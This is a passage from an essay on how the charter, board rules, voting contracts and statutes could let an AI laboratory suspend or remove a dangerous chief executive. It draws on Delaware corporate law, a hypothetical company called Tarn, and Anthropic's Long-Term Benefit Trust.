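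Delaware law is also an obstacle, because section 141(b) lets a company require more than a majority vote of the directors present but does not let it accept less. Four directors out of nine therefore cannot act as the board if all nine attend. The company would have to give the suspension power to a committee, as Tarn did, or have the charter place it in a separate body.

A company that also raised the removal threshold to six or seven votes would leave the chief safer than the ordinary majority rule does.

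#### Reasons, frozen rules and protected members

Requiring directors to publish their reasons for removing a chief executive makes abuse riskier, because others can check whether those reasons are a pretext. It also gives staff an official explanation instead of rumour. But published reasons can expose a witness or a security flaw, and careless wording can lead to a libel suit. A captured body needs to explain why it did not act, but publishing that explanation would spread accusations that may be false. The body could instead send its reasons for inaction to the reviewer in confidence, and the reviewer could order a second vote if those reasons made no sense.

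An automatic freeze would stop either side from changing the rules once a contest has begun. Delaware courts already offer some protection. In *Schnell v. Chris-Craft Industries* (1971), directors facing a challenge moved the annual meeting to an earlier date to leave their opponents less time, and the Delaware Supreme Court blocked the change even though the bylaws allowed it. An automatic freeze would avoid the delay of a lawsuit.

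At Anthropic, a freeze on all changes to the board would take away the trust's main power, which is to replace the directors it appoints. The trust may need to use that power because one of those directors refuses to act against the chief executive. If the freeze covered only the shareholders, the trust could fill its seats with people who had promised to vote for removal. The best answer may be for the trust to name alternates every year, before any dispute, and to draw only on that list during a contest. The freeze should also expire after about 90 days, or somebody could start a weak case to block an unrelated reform.

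Members need protection from retaliation because a dismissed chief may sue them personally. Delaware allows companies to pay directors' legal costs as they arise. If a company's charter or bylaws grant a right to such payment, section 145(f) generally prevents the company from withdrawing it after the events that led to the claim, unless the provision allowed for this when those events took place. A returning chief therefore could not simply cancel it. But the company also pays for members who acted out of spite, at least until a court finds that they acted in bad faith.

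Rehearsals take a day or two a year and cause some anxiety. Here they mainly help by revealing problems in the body itself, such as a member who cannot be reached for 12 hours or a vacancy that makes the required vote impossible. They also show the chief executive how the plan works. He should know the rules anyway, but he doesn't need to know which engineers would close his account, and the company can rotate that job.

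### When the chief's allies control the shareholder vote

These defences all fail if a chief executive's allies can vote to repeal them. A board that waits until a dispute begins is usually too late to prevent this. In May 2018, the Redstone family's company, National Amusements, held about 80 per cent of the votes at the broadcaster CBS. Independent directors feared that Shari Redstone would force through a merger with Viacom, which the family also controlled. They planned to give new voting shares to all shareholders, including those who had none, which would have cut the family's voting power to about 17 per cent. They asked a Delaware judge to stop the family from interfering before the board could vote on the plan. National Amusements then changed the bylaws so that the plan needed the support of 90 per cent of the directors. The judge refused the directors' request, and the two sides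 settled that September without a ruling on whether the plan was lawful.

#### Charter terms

A charter can bind a majority shareholder if it gives someone else a veto before a dispute begins. Under section 242 of Delaware's corporation law, the board must first propose any charter amendment, and holders of a majority of the votes must then approve it. If the amendment would harm the special rights of one class of stock, that class must also approve it separately. If the charter requires a larger vote for some decision, changing that requirement takes the same larger vote.

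Tarn's founder owns 55 of the 100 shares. If the charter requires 67 votes to change the removal trigger, he needs 12 of the investors' 45. If the trigger is also a special right attached to a share held by an independent trust, he needs the trust's consent as well, even if every investor votes with him.

He might still get round the charter by merging Tarn into a new company whose charter has no trigger. Delaware courts have held that a class's right to vote on amendments does not automatically extend to mergers. In *Elliott Associates v. Avatex* (1998), preferred shareholders did get a vote on such a merger, because their terms covered changes made "by merger, consolidation or otherwise". Tarn's charter should include those words and also cover a move to another state. Tesla's shareholders approved a move to Texas in June 2024, less than five months after a Delaware judge had cancelled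 Elon Musk's pay package.

Anthropic's trust shows that the veto holder is a weak point too. Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) describes three ways to amend the trust under its 2023 terms. The trustees could agree to a change with the stockholders. They could also agree to one with the directors, until the trust gained the power to elect a majority of the board. A supermajority of stockholders could act without the trustees. If the first route survived the listing and needs only an ordinary majority, the founders' votes alone could provide the stockholders' approval. Captured trustees and loyal founders could then weaken the trust together, and no other shareholder could stop them.

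Anthropic kept such routes open because it wanted to be able to correct mistakes in the trust, which it called an experiment in 2023. Complete entrenchment would also be dangerous, because nobody could then repair a trigger that was badly drafted or had fallen into the wrong hands. A delay is a good compromise. If a change to the trigger took effect only after 12 months and never applied to a pending case, shareholders could still correct an error, but no chief executive could use an amendment to avoid removal.

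The charter could also switch off special votes during a contest. Dario Amodei owns only about 2 per cent of Anthropic, Weinberg and Pau report, so his protection from other shareholders comes almost entirely from the founders' share and his colleagues' support. A clause could stop the founders from using that share to change the board for 90 days after a suspension. It would also have to halt all elections to the three general seats for the same period, or the Class A holders could take those seats while the founders could not vote.

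#### Contracts

A contract can limit how the chief votes his own shares. Section 218 of Delaware's corporation law lets shareholders agree in writing how they will vote. Tarn's founder could promise the investors that for 90 days after any suspension he will not use his 55 shares to remove a director. If he tried it on Tuesday anyway, the investors could ask a court to enforce the promise. This solves the problem of Tarn's lost week, and he gives up little, since he keeps his shares, his dividends and every other vote.

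But the people who receive a chief executive's promise can also release him from it, and investors who are making money under a dangerous chief may be glad to. He should therefore make the promise to someone with a different interest, such as a trust or a public official. OpenAI's memorandum with California's attorney general is a promise of this sort, and the company cannot waive it alone. However, the official gains some influence over the company and may use it for other purposes.

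A laboratory could also sign contracts requiring its suppliers of computing power to ignore a suspended chief's orders, even if new directors reinstate him before the review ends. This would be a strong check, because no laboratory can train a large model without computing power. But Google both supplies Anthropic with computing power and competes with it, so such a contract would give Google a say in whether its rival's reinstated chief could give orders. The contract should therefore require the supplier to follow the reviewer's signed decision and leave it no discretion.

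#### Statute

A founder who already holds most of the votes may see no reason to agree to a removal trigger, and only a statute can bind a founder who hasn't agreed to one. The statute could require every large laboratory to have its own trigger, without letting officials choose whom to remove. It could also bar shareholders from reinstating a suspended chief executive, or replacing the people who suspended him, until an independent review is finished. The government would then be enforcing the company's decision, which leaves much less room for the kind of pressure the Pentagon put on Anthropic.

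Under such a law, someone would still have to decide whether a company's trigger was good enough, and a hostile administration could reject one after another. Precise minimum terms would reduce that risk, but they would also fix today's ideas about a good trigger in law. The choice of legislature also matters. American courts generally leave a company's internal affairs to the state where it is registered, and in *VantagePoint v. Examen* (2005) Delaware's Supreme Court refused to apply a Californian rule on shareholder voting to a Delaware company. California could therefore have trouble imposing a trigger on laboratories that are based there but registered elsewhere. Delaware could impose one on its own companies, but they can move their registration to Texas or Nevada. A federal law would apply to a company whichever state it was registered in.
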